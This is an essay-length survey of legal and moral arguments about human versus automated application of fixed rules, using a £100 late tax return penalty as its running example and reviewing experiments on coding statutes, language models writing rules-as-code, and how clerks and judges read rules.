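In *Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. It then had little time to select pupils for those schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan, but he lost the case. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about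 the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without their help.

Huq applies the second part to officials who sign a machine's recommendation. He argues that an authority that relies heavily on a system must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the individual case. How thoroughly it must inquire depends on the statute and on how much weight the recommendation carries. For example, an authority that used a fraud score to stop someone's benefits would need to know whether anyone had tested the score on similar claimants.

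The argument is useful because it covers decisions that Articles 22A to 22D do not. An authority that adds a real reviewer no longer owes people the new safeguards, but it still owes them a rational decision. The argument's weakness is the standard of review. Authorities mostly choose for themselves what to inquire into, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because facts about the system become central to a rational decision once an official relies on it. Craig's position is stronger for opaque systems, because an authority could commission a superficial report on its software and a court applying the ordinary standard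 would probably accept it.

Huq's duty may also require more of an official who relies on a program than of one who relies on a colleague. In *Carrascalao*, the minister could use his staff's summaries unless something was materially wrong with them, and nobody suggested he should first have measured how often they made mistakes. The difference may be that a minister can question a colleague, who has probably done similar work before, though departments also employ new and careless people. An authority that knew its clerks often misread medical letters would have just as much reason to inquire. The duty is also weaker where the law leaves less choice. Huq cites a 2019 ruling that the wider an official's discretion, the more it matters that he has the relevant information. For the £100 penalty, reading the program's single condition and testing it on a few dates would be enough.

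### The reviewer who only signs

If a rule stops applying once a person is involved in a decision, an organisation has a reason to provide only the minimum involvement that regulators will accept. It can keep the software, pay someone to click "approve" and tell regulators that a person decides. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes that the researcher Ben Wagner named this arrangement "quasi-automation" in 2019. It also describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame when the system fails. Nominal review can therefore harm both the worker or taxpayer, who loses safeguards, and the reviewer, who becomes responsible for a result he had no real chance to change.

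An organisation's incentive to add a human reviewer depends on what it avoids by doing so. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a reviewer can make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful. In Britain, most solely automated decisions are now lawful, so a reviewer only spares the organisation the duties to inform people and hear their objections. A company with a good appeals process might decide that openly automating its decisions costs less than paying people to approve them with a click.

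Regulators usually say that token involvement does not count, and Uber's experience in Amsterdam and its 2026 fine show that they can enforce this. But an outsider rarely knows how a reviewer spent his time. California deals with this through the burden of proof. Once an employer is shown to have used a system, it must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. The ICO wants organisations to record what the reviewer did, but a record can also be a formality. The minister's draft reasons listed everything he was supposed to have considered, and the decisive evidence against him came from the timestamps on his officials' emails.

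*Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) proposes closing the loophole by reading "decision" broadly enough to include a machine's recommendation. The recommendation would then be a solely automated decision in its own right, even if a person later signed off on it. The paper predates the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU took much the same approach to credit scores.

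They acknowledge the objection that this makes the word "solely" redundant. If every recommendation is a decision, Article 22 covers almost any office in which software gives advice. The CJEU's narrower version would exclude a recommendation that reviewers often reject, so "solely" keeps some meaning. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether clerks checked the result. Clerks who carefully check the £100 date test will agree with it nearly every time, because it is nearly always right about the dates, and so will clerks who never look. Override rates can distinguish the two groups only if someone also knows how often the machine was wrong.

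## Moral arguments for and against treating the two differently

A clerk who checks every date and a clerk who checks none will usually send the taxpayer with appendicitis the same £100 notice. If it still matters which of them handled her return, or whether a program did, the reason must be something other than the result. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several reasons, mostly with judges, juries or learned models in mind. A harder test of these reasons is a clerk who must apply a £100 rule with no exception for illness and has no power to reduce or cancel a penalty.

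### Recognising a person

The argument from dignity is that whoever decides about a person must treat her as a person and not as an object. This requires the ability to recognise her as a person, which a program lacks. A program's decision would therefore wrong her even if it were correct.

German law gives weight to human dignity. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court against a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court objected to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. But "dignity" has many meanings. Huq cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices alone had used the word in five ways. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, note that recent debates tend to connect it with the intrinsic value of each person.

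If dignity means recognition, a clerk who sees only two dates and a button gives a person no more recognition than the program does. A clerk who opens the return may recognise a frightened patient, but he must still charge her exactly what he would charge someone who forgot. She gains only that a person read what she wrote, though that may be worth something. *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion* describes how legal decision-making provides a human encounter that people consider essential to feeling heard. Adam Perry, in defending participation, also values being heard, but by an official who could act on what he heard.

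Huq doubts that meeting an official is always dignified. In a busy welfare office, a claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a minute and perhaps dislikes her. He thinks impersonal treatment by a machine might protect her dignity better. Some taxpayers would also prefer that nobody read about their medical problems. This is a good objection to assuming that everyone wants a human decision, but it doesn't justify refusing a conversation with an official to those who want one. Dignity is therefore a stronger reason to let the taxpayer reach a person than to have a person compare the dates.

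### The power to refuse, report or show mercy

A clerk who is not allowed to make exceptions can still refuse to send a notice, resign, complain to his superiors or tell a newspaper. A fixed-rule program can do none of these things. An unjust rule does less damage if the people who carry it out can resist it in these ways, so replacing them with a program would remove a safeguard, even if no clerk had ever used it.

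McCann makes a related point, drawing on Bernardo Zacka's work on front-line officials. Zacka wants these officials, as a group, to keep diverse moral dispositions so that an office does not see every case in the same narrow way. A strict clerk and a sympathetic one will notice different things about a late return, but a program applies the same conditions in every office.

The argument applies even to a clerk with no leeway, because he can refuse to apply a rule even when the law forbids him to. But people also refuse to carry out good rules. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, although the law left her no choice. A program would have issued them. The power to refuse is a safeguard only if clerks use it against bad rules more often than against good ones. Reporting a problem is less risky, since it leaves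 the decision to someone with authority.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy, which cannot be automated even in principle. If so, a legal system run entirely by machines would be inhumane. Huq replies that mercy is by definition discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and the hope of receiving it cannot support a right to a human decision.

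Huq's reply answers the argument for an individual right, but not the argument for preserving mercy in the system. A government can have good reason to keep the power of pardon even though no prisoner is entitled to a pardon. The tax clerk, however, can show mercy only by falsifying the date. Anyone who wants mercy there should object to the rule's lack of exceptions, which is equally harsh whether a clerk or a program enforces the rule. How lenient officials are in practice is a separate question that requires field evidence.

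### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" because a person it harms can find no one responsible. Software seems to fit the description even better. If someone must answer for every use of public power, and a program cannot answer for anything, then it seems no program should exercise public power.

The conclusion follows only if nobody else answers for what the program does, and rules of attribution already make a minister or a tax authority responsible for its output. Arendt was also describing offices full of people. A clerk with no leeway can truthfully say that he did not write the rule, and so can his supervisor. But the clerk does answer for his own work, and his employer can discipline him if he misreads 30 January as 9 February. When a program misreads a date, somebody answers for it only if the authority has assigned someone to check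 its work. This is a reason to assign someone to check rather than to bring back the clerk.

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) bases a different argument on Arendt, who valued occasions on which people meet as equals, exchange opinions and sometimes begin something new. The paper argues that such occasions teach citizens the habits a democracy needs, and that algorithms threaten to leave fewer of them, especially for less privileged people. A tax counter is an unlikely place for such an occasion, because the clerk and the taxpayer do not meet as equals and nothing they say to each other can change the penalty. The argument is stronger where people discuss what the rule should be.

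### Acting for reasons

Immanuel Kant imagined a shopkeeper who does his duty by charging an inexperienced customer the fair price, but only because honesty is good for business. A program is like the shopkeeper in that it produces the result the law requires, but not for the right reason. A clerk can charge £100 because he understands that the law requires it. If a decision is legitimate only when somebody makes it for the right legal reasons, the program's output is not a legitimate decision, however accurate it is. The Australian judges in *Pintarich* came close to this view when they held that a decision requires a mental process.

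Hardly anyone asks why a clerk applied a rule correctly. If he charges the £100 penalty for a late tax return because he wants to finish by five o'clock, the penalty is just as valid. His motives matter when they are bad, for example if he looks harder for late returns from people with foreign names. A program that compares a filing date with a deadline has no such motive.

Huq adds that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case. He also argues that software does have reasons behind it, which people supplied when they designed it. That is plainly true of the date check, because Parliament's reasons for penalising late returns are the same whether a clerk or a program compares the dates.

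The argument is stronger where explaining the decision is part of the job. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if he agrees. The claimant then receives an explanation that appears to be the referee's own reasoning but may only be reasoning he was willing to accept. The same problem arose without AI in *Carrascalao*, where officials drafted the minister's reasons. It does not arise for the date check, because there is nothing to explain beyond the two dates.

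### A decision-maker who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should remain the judges even if machines become better at judging by every practical measure. They reason that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she could have been in the same position, and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine never stands trial, so they conclude that it should not judge people, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for mach
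 jurors when machines can also be defendants.

Human officials can sometimes change places with the people they make decisions about, and machines cannot, but many human decisions don't allow for it either. A tax clerk could fall ill just before his own return is due, but an immigration officer who is a British citizen could never be in Jeanell Hippolyte's position, because he cannot be refused permission to live in Britain. If public power were legitimate only when the two could change places, much of immigration law would already be illegitimate.

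A juror who thinks she might have been the defendant can let that thought affect her verdict. A clerk with no leeway may have the same thought, but he still has to send the notice. In his case, self-rule depends on who made the rule. A member of Parliament who voted for the £100 penalty must pay it if her own return is late, whether a clerk or a program sends the notice.

### One bad rule everywhere

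In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) start from the position that an arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. She is hurting her own company, but the applicants have no right to make her pursue her interests sensibly. She would wrong them if, for example, she had promised to use other criteria or her choice amounted to racial discrimination.

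The moral question changes when many employers use the same software. More than a third of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies, used one company's tool to screen applicants, so a flaw in such a tool could lead many employers to reject the same person. Even competing tools may make the same mistake if their makers trained them on the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a wide range of important opportunities requires a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers may not be justified if the exclusion is severe.

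One proposal is to add some randomness. Suppose ten applicants are well qualified and several equally good models each find nine of them, but each model misses a different person. If every employer uses the same model, one good applicant never gets an interview. All ten have a chance if the software instead picks a model at random for each decision.

Creel and Hellman were writing about hiring and lending, where the law leaves employers and lenders a lot of freedom. Decisions bound by a rule differ in two ways. First, a British taxpayer with a reasonable excuse has a legal right not to pay the penalty, so even one mistaken penalty wrongs her, whatever happens to anyone else. Second, a tax authority cannot draw lots to decide who owes a £100 penalty.

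A country also has only one national tax authority, so clerks who must follow its manual exactly spread a bad rule as widely as software does. People would escape the rule only when clerks disobeyed the manual or made mistakes, and those lapses would provide some of the randomness that Creel and Hellman want to add deliberately.

Software can still make a bad rule worse by making it cheap to enforce. Huq notes that machine decisions lower the cost of using state power, and that requiring a human role can limit its use. An authority that has to pay clerks might not pursue small penalties. He thinks such a limit is sometimes desirable, as with lethal drones, but he sees it as a choice about institutional design rather than an individual right.

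### The case for equal treatment

Several of these replies come from Huq's case against a general right to a human decision. His most relevant argument for the £100 rule depends on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fixes in advance which fact counts, while under a standard, such as "drive reasonably", almost any fact might count. Huq argues that when a program applies a rule, a person gains little from offering new facts to a human, since the law has already made them irrelevant. If only the date matters, for example, being in hospital doesn't change the result.

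This is nearly decisive for the clerk with no leeway. But it assumes that the program contains the whole of the law and has the right facts. The date check omits British law's exception for reasonable excuses, and a taxpayer might say that her return actually arrived on 30 January. Huq discusses a factual mistake of this sort, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

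Huq responds that a system should be judged by all its cases. Unlike Catherine Taylor, some people who appeal will have no case or will lie, and those with money and education will probably appeal more often. Reviewers will not always be able to tell good appeals from bad ones. He would rather improve the data and audit the software, and he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. In 2020 he also thought that machines were unsuited to decisions with a moral element, which would seem to rule out having them decide whether an excuse is reasonable.

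But auditing the system and hearing the individual are compatible. Catherine Taylor's complaint is the kind of evidence an auditor needs, and Huq himself allows that individual reviews might help diagnose wider problems. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, argue for treating people and machines alike. Critics say that digital algorithms are complex, inscrutable and prone to bias. Coglianese and Lai reply that the human brain also works algorithmically, through complex neural networks, and that governments make collective decisions by following set procedures. If human decisions have the same faults, those faults are no reason to reject only the machine. Coglianese and Lai would choose whichever kind of algorithm works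 better for a particular task.

Calling a judge's mind an algorithm uses the word loosely, and the comparison does not address objections unrelated to performance, such as the one about changing places. The comparison fits a clerk with no leeway much better, because his job, like that of Turing's human computer, is to carry out an algorithm.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that infer the benefits of machines from the flaws of human judgment. They say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which a simple comparison of flaws misses. This is a fair reply for decisions about parole or an excuse for lateness, but checking whether 9 February is after 31 January involves no such considerations.

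### Individual justice

Some people defend human judgment on grounds other than accuracy. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. If individual justice matters, some decisions must stay with people.

A fixed rule, however, is already a generalisation. Whoever wrote the £100 rule decided in advance that every late return should incur the same penalty, so a clerk who must obey it cannot give the taxpayer individual justice. Binns's argument is a good reason to give clerks some leeway, or to let someone else hear exceptions, but not to prefer a clerk with no leeway to a program.

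Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms used in court conflict with individualised justice because they rely on patterns in whole populations. The date check, by contrast, relies on a fact about one return. Huq explains why this difference can matter with the example of a laptop screen that is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If it had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would not. A model that fined people because they resembled late filers would be like the owner. The date check is like the friend, at least if the records are right, because it would have produced no penalty if the taxpayer had filed on time.

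### A double standard about transparency

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people demand more openness from machines than they could ever get from other people. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers; if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent; therefore, the worry is a mistake.

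Hill rejects this argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. One weakness in the argument is that it treats "no worse than people" as "good enough". If both are too opaque and the machine is easier to improve, it makes sense to improve the machine. On the other side, Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the double standard to a mistaken belief that people understand how other humans decide.

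None of this counts against the automated date check, because its one condition is easier to inspect than a clerk's reasoning. The clerk might not even remember why he set one file aside and not another. If transparency were the only concern, the law would restrict the clerk before the date check.

### Counting the errors

Whether clerks get fewer cases wrong than a program depends heavily on how often they make mistakes. In an invented example, a rule misjudges 2% of 100,000 cases, giving 2,000 people a result they should not have. A program that applies the rule perfectly gets all 2,000 wrong. Clerks who are free to depart from the rule catch 30% of these cases, leaving 1,400 wrong, but they also make random mistakes in 3% of the other 98,000, which adds 2,940. Their total is 4,340 errors, more than twice the program's.

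The clerks' good judgment helps 600 people, so the two methods tie when the clerks' random mistakes harm 600 others, which is an error rate of 600 ÷ 98,000, or about 0.6%. In general, if the rule misjudges a share *m* of cases and clerks catch a share *c* of those, the clerks do better only if their random error rate is below *cm* ÷ (1 − *m*).

At an error rate of 3%, clerks would get more cases wrong than the program even if they caught all 2,000 of the rule's errors, because they would make 2,940 mistakes of their own. If they still caught 30% of the rule's errors, they would get fewer cases wrong than the program only if the rule was wrong in more than about 9% of cases. Clerks with no leeway catch none of the rule's errors, so at the same error rate they would get 4,940 cases wrong.

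Huq gives a real example of how extra human judgment can go badly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq acknowledges that disparities alone do not prove the new system worse, because whether it is worse depends on what punishment is for.

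The count treats all errors as equal, though wrongly charging a sick person £100 seems worse than wrongly letting someone off. It also leaves out the value of being heard and ignores who suffers. The program's 2,000 errors may fall on the same kind of person every year, such as people in hospital, while the clerks' random errors fall on anybody. Creel and Hellman would prefer the errors spread out. But the program's errors have a common cause, so one change to the rule could correct them all, whereas the clerks' mistakes have to be found one at a time.

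It also leaves out the option of using both. Suppose the program decides first and people can ask a clerk to review the result. Half of the 2,000 people with wrong results ask for a review, along with 4,000 people whose results were right. At the same rates as before, the clerks correct 300 errors and introduce 120, so the total falls to 1,820, which is lower than with either method alone. Huq's doubts about appeals apply here, since people with bad cases may be good at persuading clerks. But the clerks would have to wrongly change more than 7.5% of the 4,000 right results before appeals added more errors than they corrected.

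### Which arguments also apply to clerks

| Argument | Main objection | The clerk with no leeway |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Machines as such | Meets it only if he reads the file |
| Power to refuse or report | Machines as such | Keeps this power |
| Acting for reasons | Machines as such | Can meet it, but few people check |
| Changing places | Machines as such | Meets it only if the rule could apply to him |
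| Mercy | Rigidity | Has none to give |
| Individual justice | Rigidity | Cannot provide it |
| Exclusion everywhere | Scale | Contributes to it if all clerks follow one manual |
| Rule by nobody | Missing recourse | Answers for his mistakes but not for the rule |
| Opacity | Missing recourse | Harder to inspect than a date check |

Of the four arguments about machines as such, only the one about refusing and reporting would make much practical difference to the taxpayer. A clerk who recognises her, acts for the right reasons and could be in her place still sends the £100 notice. But if he tells his supervisor that the rule is penalising people in hospital, the authority might change it.

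The other five arguments do not depend on replacing the program with a person. An authority can write an exception for sudden illness, test a rule before applying it nationally, name an official who is responsible for it and let taxpayers challenge the result. These measures would help people whether clerks or programs sent the notices. Adam-Prassl similarly proposes that the law should also foster human agency in other ways, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough.

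## Experiments on whether people and programs apply a written rule alike

The puzzle of the £100 penalty depends on a clerk and a program giving the same answer for every date. That is easy to imagine for a rule that compares two dates, but most rules are longer, and somebody has to turn them into code before a program can apply them. Several groups of researchers have tested how reliably people do this. Others have tested how closely people follow a rule's wording when they apply it themselves.

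### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of West Point, the US military academy, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog asked programmers to automate a speed limit. They chose this law because it looks simple, since a car is either going faster than the limit or it isn't. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers each wrote a program independently. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks.

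The students worked with real speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. They received one of three sets of instructions. The first group had to enforce the letter of the law. The second had to enforce its intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains meant tolerating minor infractions. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers talked them through it.

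Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, while the "intent" group issued one for the same drive. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, and never by more than 10. Individual programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. When asked, most of the students said they would not want such a system to monitor their own driving.

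The researchers caused part of the gap between 498 and one by telling one group to be strict and another to be lenient. But they also found that reasonable programmers interpreted the same task very differently, and that the written specification reduced the variation.

No police officers assessed the same drive, so the experiment compares programs only with one another. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives a rough idea of human enforcement on that commuting route, where the police stationed at most two cars on any given day, and often none.

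### Where the interpretation enters

An officer with a speed gun takes a reading as a car passes and stops the car once if the reading is above his own threshold, which is commonly 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit. A speeding law written for officers doesn't need to say how many offences a driver commits in an hour, but a programmer with a continuous stream of readings has to decide how many to count.

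Suppose the speed limit is 55 and a sensor records these speeds, one per second: 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 56, 58, 61, 57, 54. The number of tickets depends on how the program counts violations.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading above 55 | 7 |
| One for each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| The same, but runs less than five seconds apart count as one | 1 |
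| One for every reading more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| One for every reading more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |
| One for every reading above 55, using only the first, fifth and ninth readings | 1 |

Three choices produce these differences. The first is the sampling interval. If each reading above the limit earns a ticket, a sensor that takes twice as many readings will lead to about twice as many tickets for the same driver. If the Prius had recorded its speed once a second, 498 readings above the limit would represent just over eight minutes of driving.

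The second choice is where one offence ends and the next begins. The driver in the example drops to 54 for one second. A programmer can count the speeding before and after that drop as two offences or as one, and can also decide whether a longer offence deserves a larger fine.

The third is the tolerance. A margin of 10 miles per hour would have removed every ticket from the real drive. A good argument for some margin is that the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. A programmer who sets the margin at 5 is making a policy decision, perhaps without noticing.

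Hartzog and colleagues point out that a driver rushing someone to hospital may also have a defence of necessity, but speed data alone would not reveal it.

The £100 penalty leaves fewer of these choices open. Parliament set one initial penalty for each late return and allowed no margin of a day or two. A return also normally has a single date of receipt, though a programmer still has to decide how to treat one sent at 11:59 pm but recorded by the server at 12:01 am. But the speeding experiment mainly shows what happens when a law has relied on officials to supply details it leaves out.

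### Several coders and one statute

The West Point students had no legal training, which might explain some of their disagreements. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) therefore asked legally trained people to convert the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the code, partly by hand and partly with software, made the coders' rules much more similar, but the coders still had trouble interpreting the provisions.

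*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post by gauntlet173, gives figures from a conference talk by Witt about an experiment with three coders. The similarity of their rules rose from 16% to 38% after cleaning. These figures describe how the rules were written. Two coders can build a rule from different parts and still get the same answer in every case, so 38% similarity does not mean that the programs would disagree 62% of the time.

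A better method may help people code legislation. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tests a new procedure for translating legislation into a formal logic designed for obligations and exceptions, and reports a significant improvement over an earlier experiment.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software that gives legal advice. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and tended to apply harsher standards than the law does. The participants were still generally confident in their work. This is stronger evidence than a measure of similarity, because a person relying on such a tool could lose a right that the statute gives them.

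Governments often separate legal expertise from programming expertise. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, found that programmers in French agencies work from a specification in ordinary language, "often never referring back to the original statute text". Merigoux and his colleagues designed a programming language, also called Catala, in which code is structured like a statute, with a general rule followed by exceptions. They expect lawyers to review the code as programmers write it.

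This approach has found real mistakes. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a Catala version of the French family benefit rules matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits. Researchers also found small choices of interpretation in housing benefits, but through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing results. Comparing two programs reveals a problem only where their results differ, so it misses any doubtful choice that both programmers made.

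### Policies that change when they become code

The US government invited public comments before it adopted its disability grid, but the public has no chance to comment when a programmer changes a policy by accident. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review.

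One of Citron's examples is the American food stamp programme, which helps people on low incomes buy food. Unemployed adults without children could receive food stamps for only three months, subject to six exceptions. Those exceptions referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. She warns that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The agency would then have a stricter policy than the one Congress and the regulators had adopted, although nobody had proposed or voted for the change.

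Colorado's benefits system shows that such mistakes can be large. After its launch in September 2004, the system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about medical assistance, food stamps and welfare. Citron attributes many of them to programmers who mistranslated rules. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. Years later, people still could not easily tell whether a wrong decision about them came from a badly coded rule or from a mistake about their circumstances.

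These figures do not isolate the effect of translation, since a new computer system can go wrong in many ways. They also do not suggest that programmers set out to make policy. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that the wrong rules got into benefits systems "more often by mistake or inattention".

Clerks can simplify a policy too. Citron cites an earlier warning that staff who assess food stamp claims might also apply the three-month limit without its exceptions. But different clerks would probably forget different exceptions, and a supervisor comparing their files might notice that similar people had received different answers. A program that omits an exception omits it for everyone, so its decisions look consistent, and someone has to compare them with the original policy to find the mistake.

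### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write the code themselves. A team at Georgetown University tested this on the rules for SNAP (formerly food stamps) and Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments that the team completed in early 2025, covering seven states.

In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules. Without the official policy documents, it got no income or asset limit right in any state, although it was right every time about citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Giving it the documents largely solved this problem. In another experiment, the model wrote software to decide whether someone was eligible. A simple request produced unusable code. Detailed instructions that addressed the first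 attempt's faults worked best, but the results were still only partly correct. When the model wrote a summary, then an outline and then the program, errors could carry over from one step to the next, and the final code did not run.

Those models are now old, and later trials have done much better, especially when researchers added checks. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) found that models working alone struggled to write accurate tax software from legal text. Results improved when several AI agents shared the work and one of them ran metamorphic tests, which compare answers for related cases. For example, if two taxpayers are identical except that one has a larger deduction, the program should not charge that person more tax. A tester can spot such an error without knowing how much either person owes.

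Researchers measure success in very different ways. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into the programming language Catala, and 88.8% of the resulting code was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code follows the language's grammar but can still misapply the law, for example by charging the £100 penalty to everyone who filed on time.

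*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026) tested whether language models could correctly turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs. The most advanced model was 66% accurate on its own. The researchers then added a system that checked each cell of a form against returns people had written for OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and made the model repair the faulty parts. The resulting programs were correct in every cell of 51 returns that the researchers had held back for testing.

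This result suggests that careful checking can remove most ordinary coding errors. Such checking depends on having returns with answers that people already trust. A new law has none, so somebody must first decide what the right answers are, and the coders in the copyright and bankruptcy experiments had trouble doing that. Tax forms also make the job easier because officials have already broken the law into numbered lines and calculations.

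Laws also change, but *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* examined 61 studies and found none that tested both finding the law in force at a given time and turning a statute into code. A British tax program will need to do both from April 2027, when the points system replaces the £100 penalty, because some older returns may still fall under the old rules.

### How people read a rule

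How a clerk would apply a rule is also uncertain, because people disagree about what following a rule means. Lawyers often discuss this using the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but Hart asked whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it hardly threatens the peace and safety that the ban presumably protects.

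*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports experiments based on this debate. Participants judged whether someone had violated a rule in cases where the person had or had not broken its words, and had or had not acted against its purpose. Both text and purpose affected the answers, but the text generally mattered more. Purpose had more influence when the conditions encouraged spontaneous judgment, and participants kept closer to the text when the conditions encouraged analysis.

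A larger project by Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, included a survey experiment in 15 countries. People again tended to follow the text, though how strongly varied considerably between countries. Legal experts followed it more closely than laypeople did. In a separate game, participants became more literal when they had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. Officials in a large tax authority face a similar problem, since they are supposed to treat taxpayers alike without discussing every file. Training and the need for consistency may therefore bring clerks closer than laypeople to the way a program applies a rule.

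In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), Flanagan, Struchiner, Hannikainen and colleagues made some participants answer quickly and others wait before answering. Participants under time pressure were more likely to depart from the literal rule than those who had time to reflect.

The participants had already read the facts that might excuse someone, so these results don't show that busy clerks are more merciful. In an office, time pressure affects what people know as well as how they think about it. A clerk with 200 returns to process by five o'clock may never read the line about the hospital, and so would have no reason to show mercy.

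People can also be stricter than the text. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people may consider someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law without technically breaking it. Suppose a taxpayer files an almost blank return on 30 January to beat the deadline. The return would pass the date check, but a clerk might object to it and be tempted to penalise her even if the rule did not allow that.

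### Judges in an experiment

Judges have more training in applying law than almost anyone, but experiments suggest that they too respond to facts that should not matter. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international criminal tribunal. They randomly varied an earlier ruling on the same issue, and also made the defendant more or less sympathetic in legally irrelevant ways.

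The judges' decisions depended strongly on the defendant, while the earlier ruling had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed law and policy and did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. The experiment had only about eight judges for each of the four versions of the case, so it could have missed a modest effect of the earlier ruling.

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Judges in the Lab*, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. This time the judges also chose a prison sentence, after seeing a short, medium or long sentence suggested as a starting point. The earlier ruling had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effects of the irrelevant facts about the defendant and of the suggested sentence.

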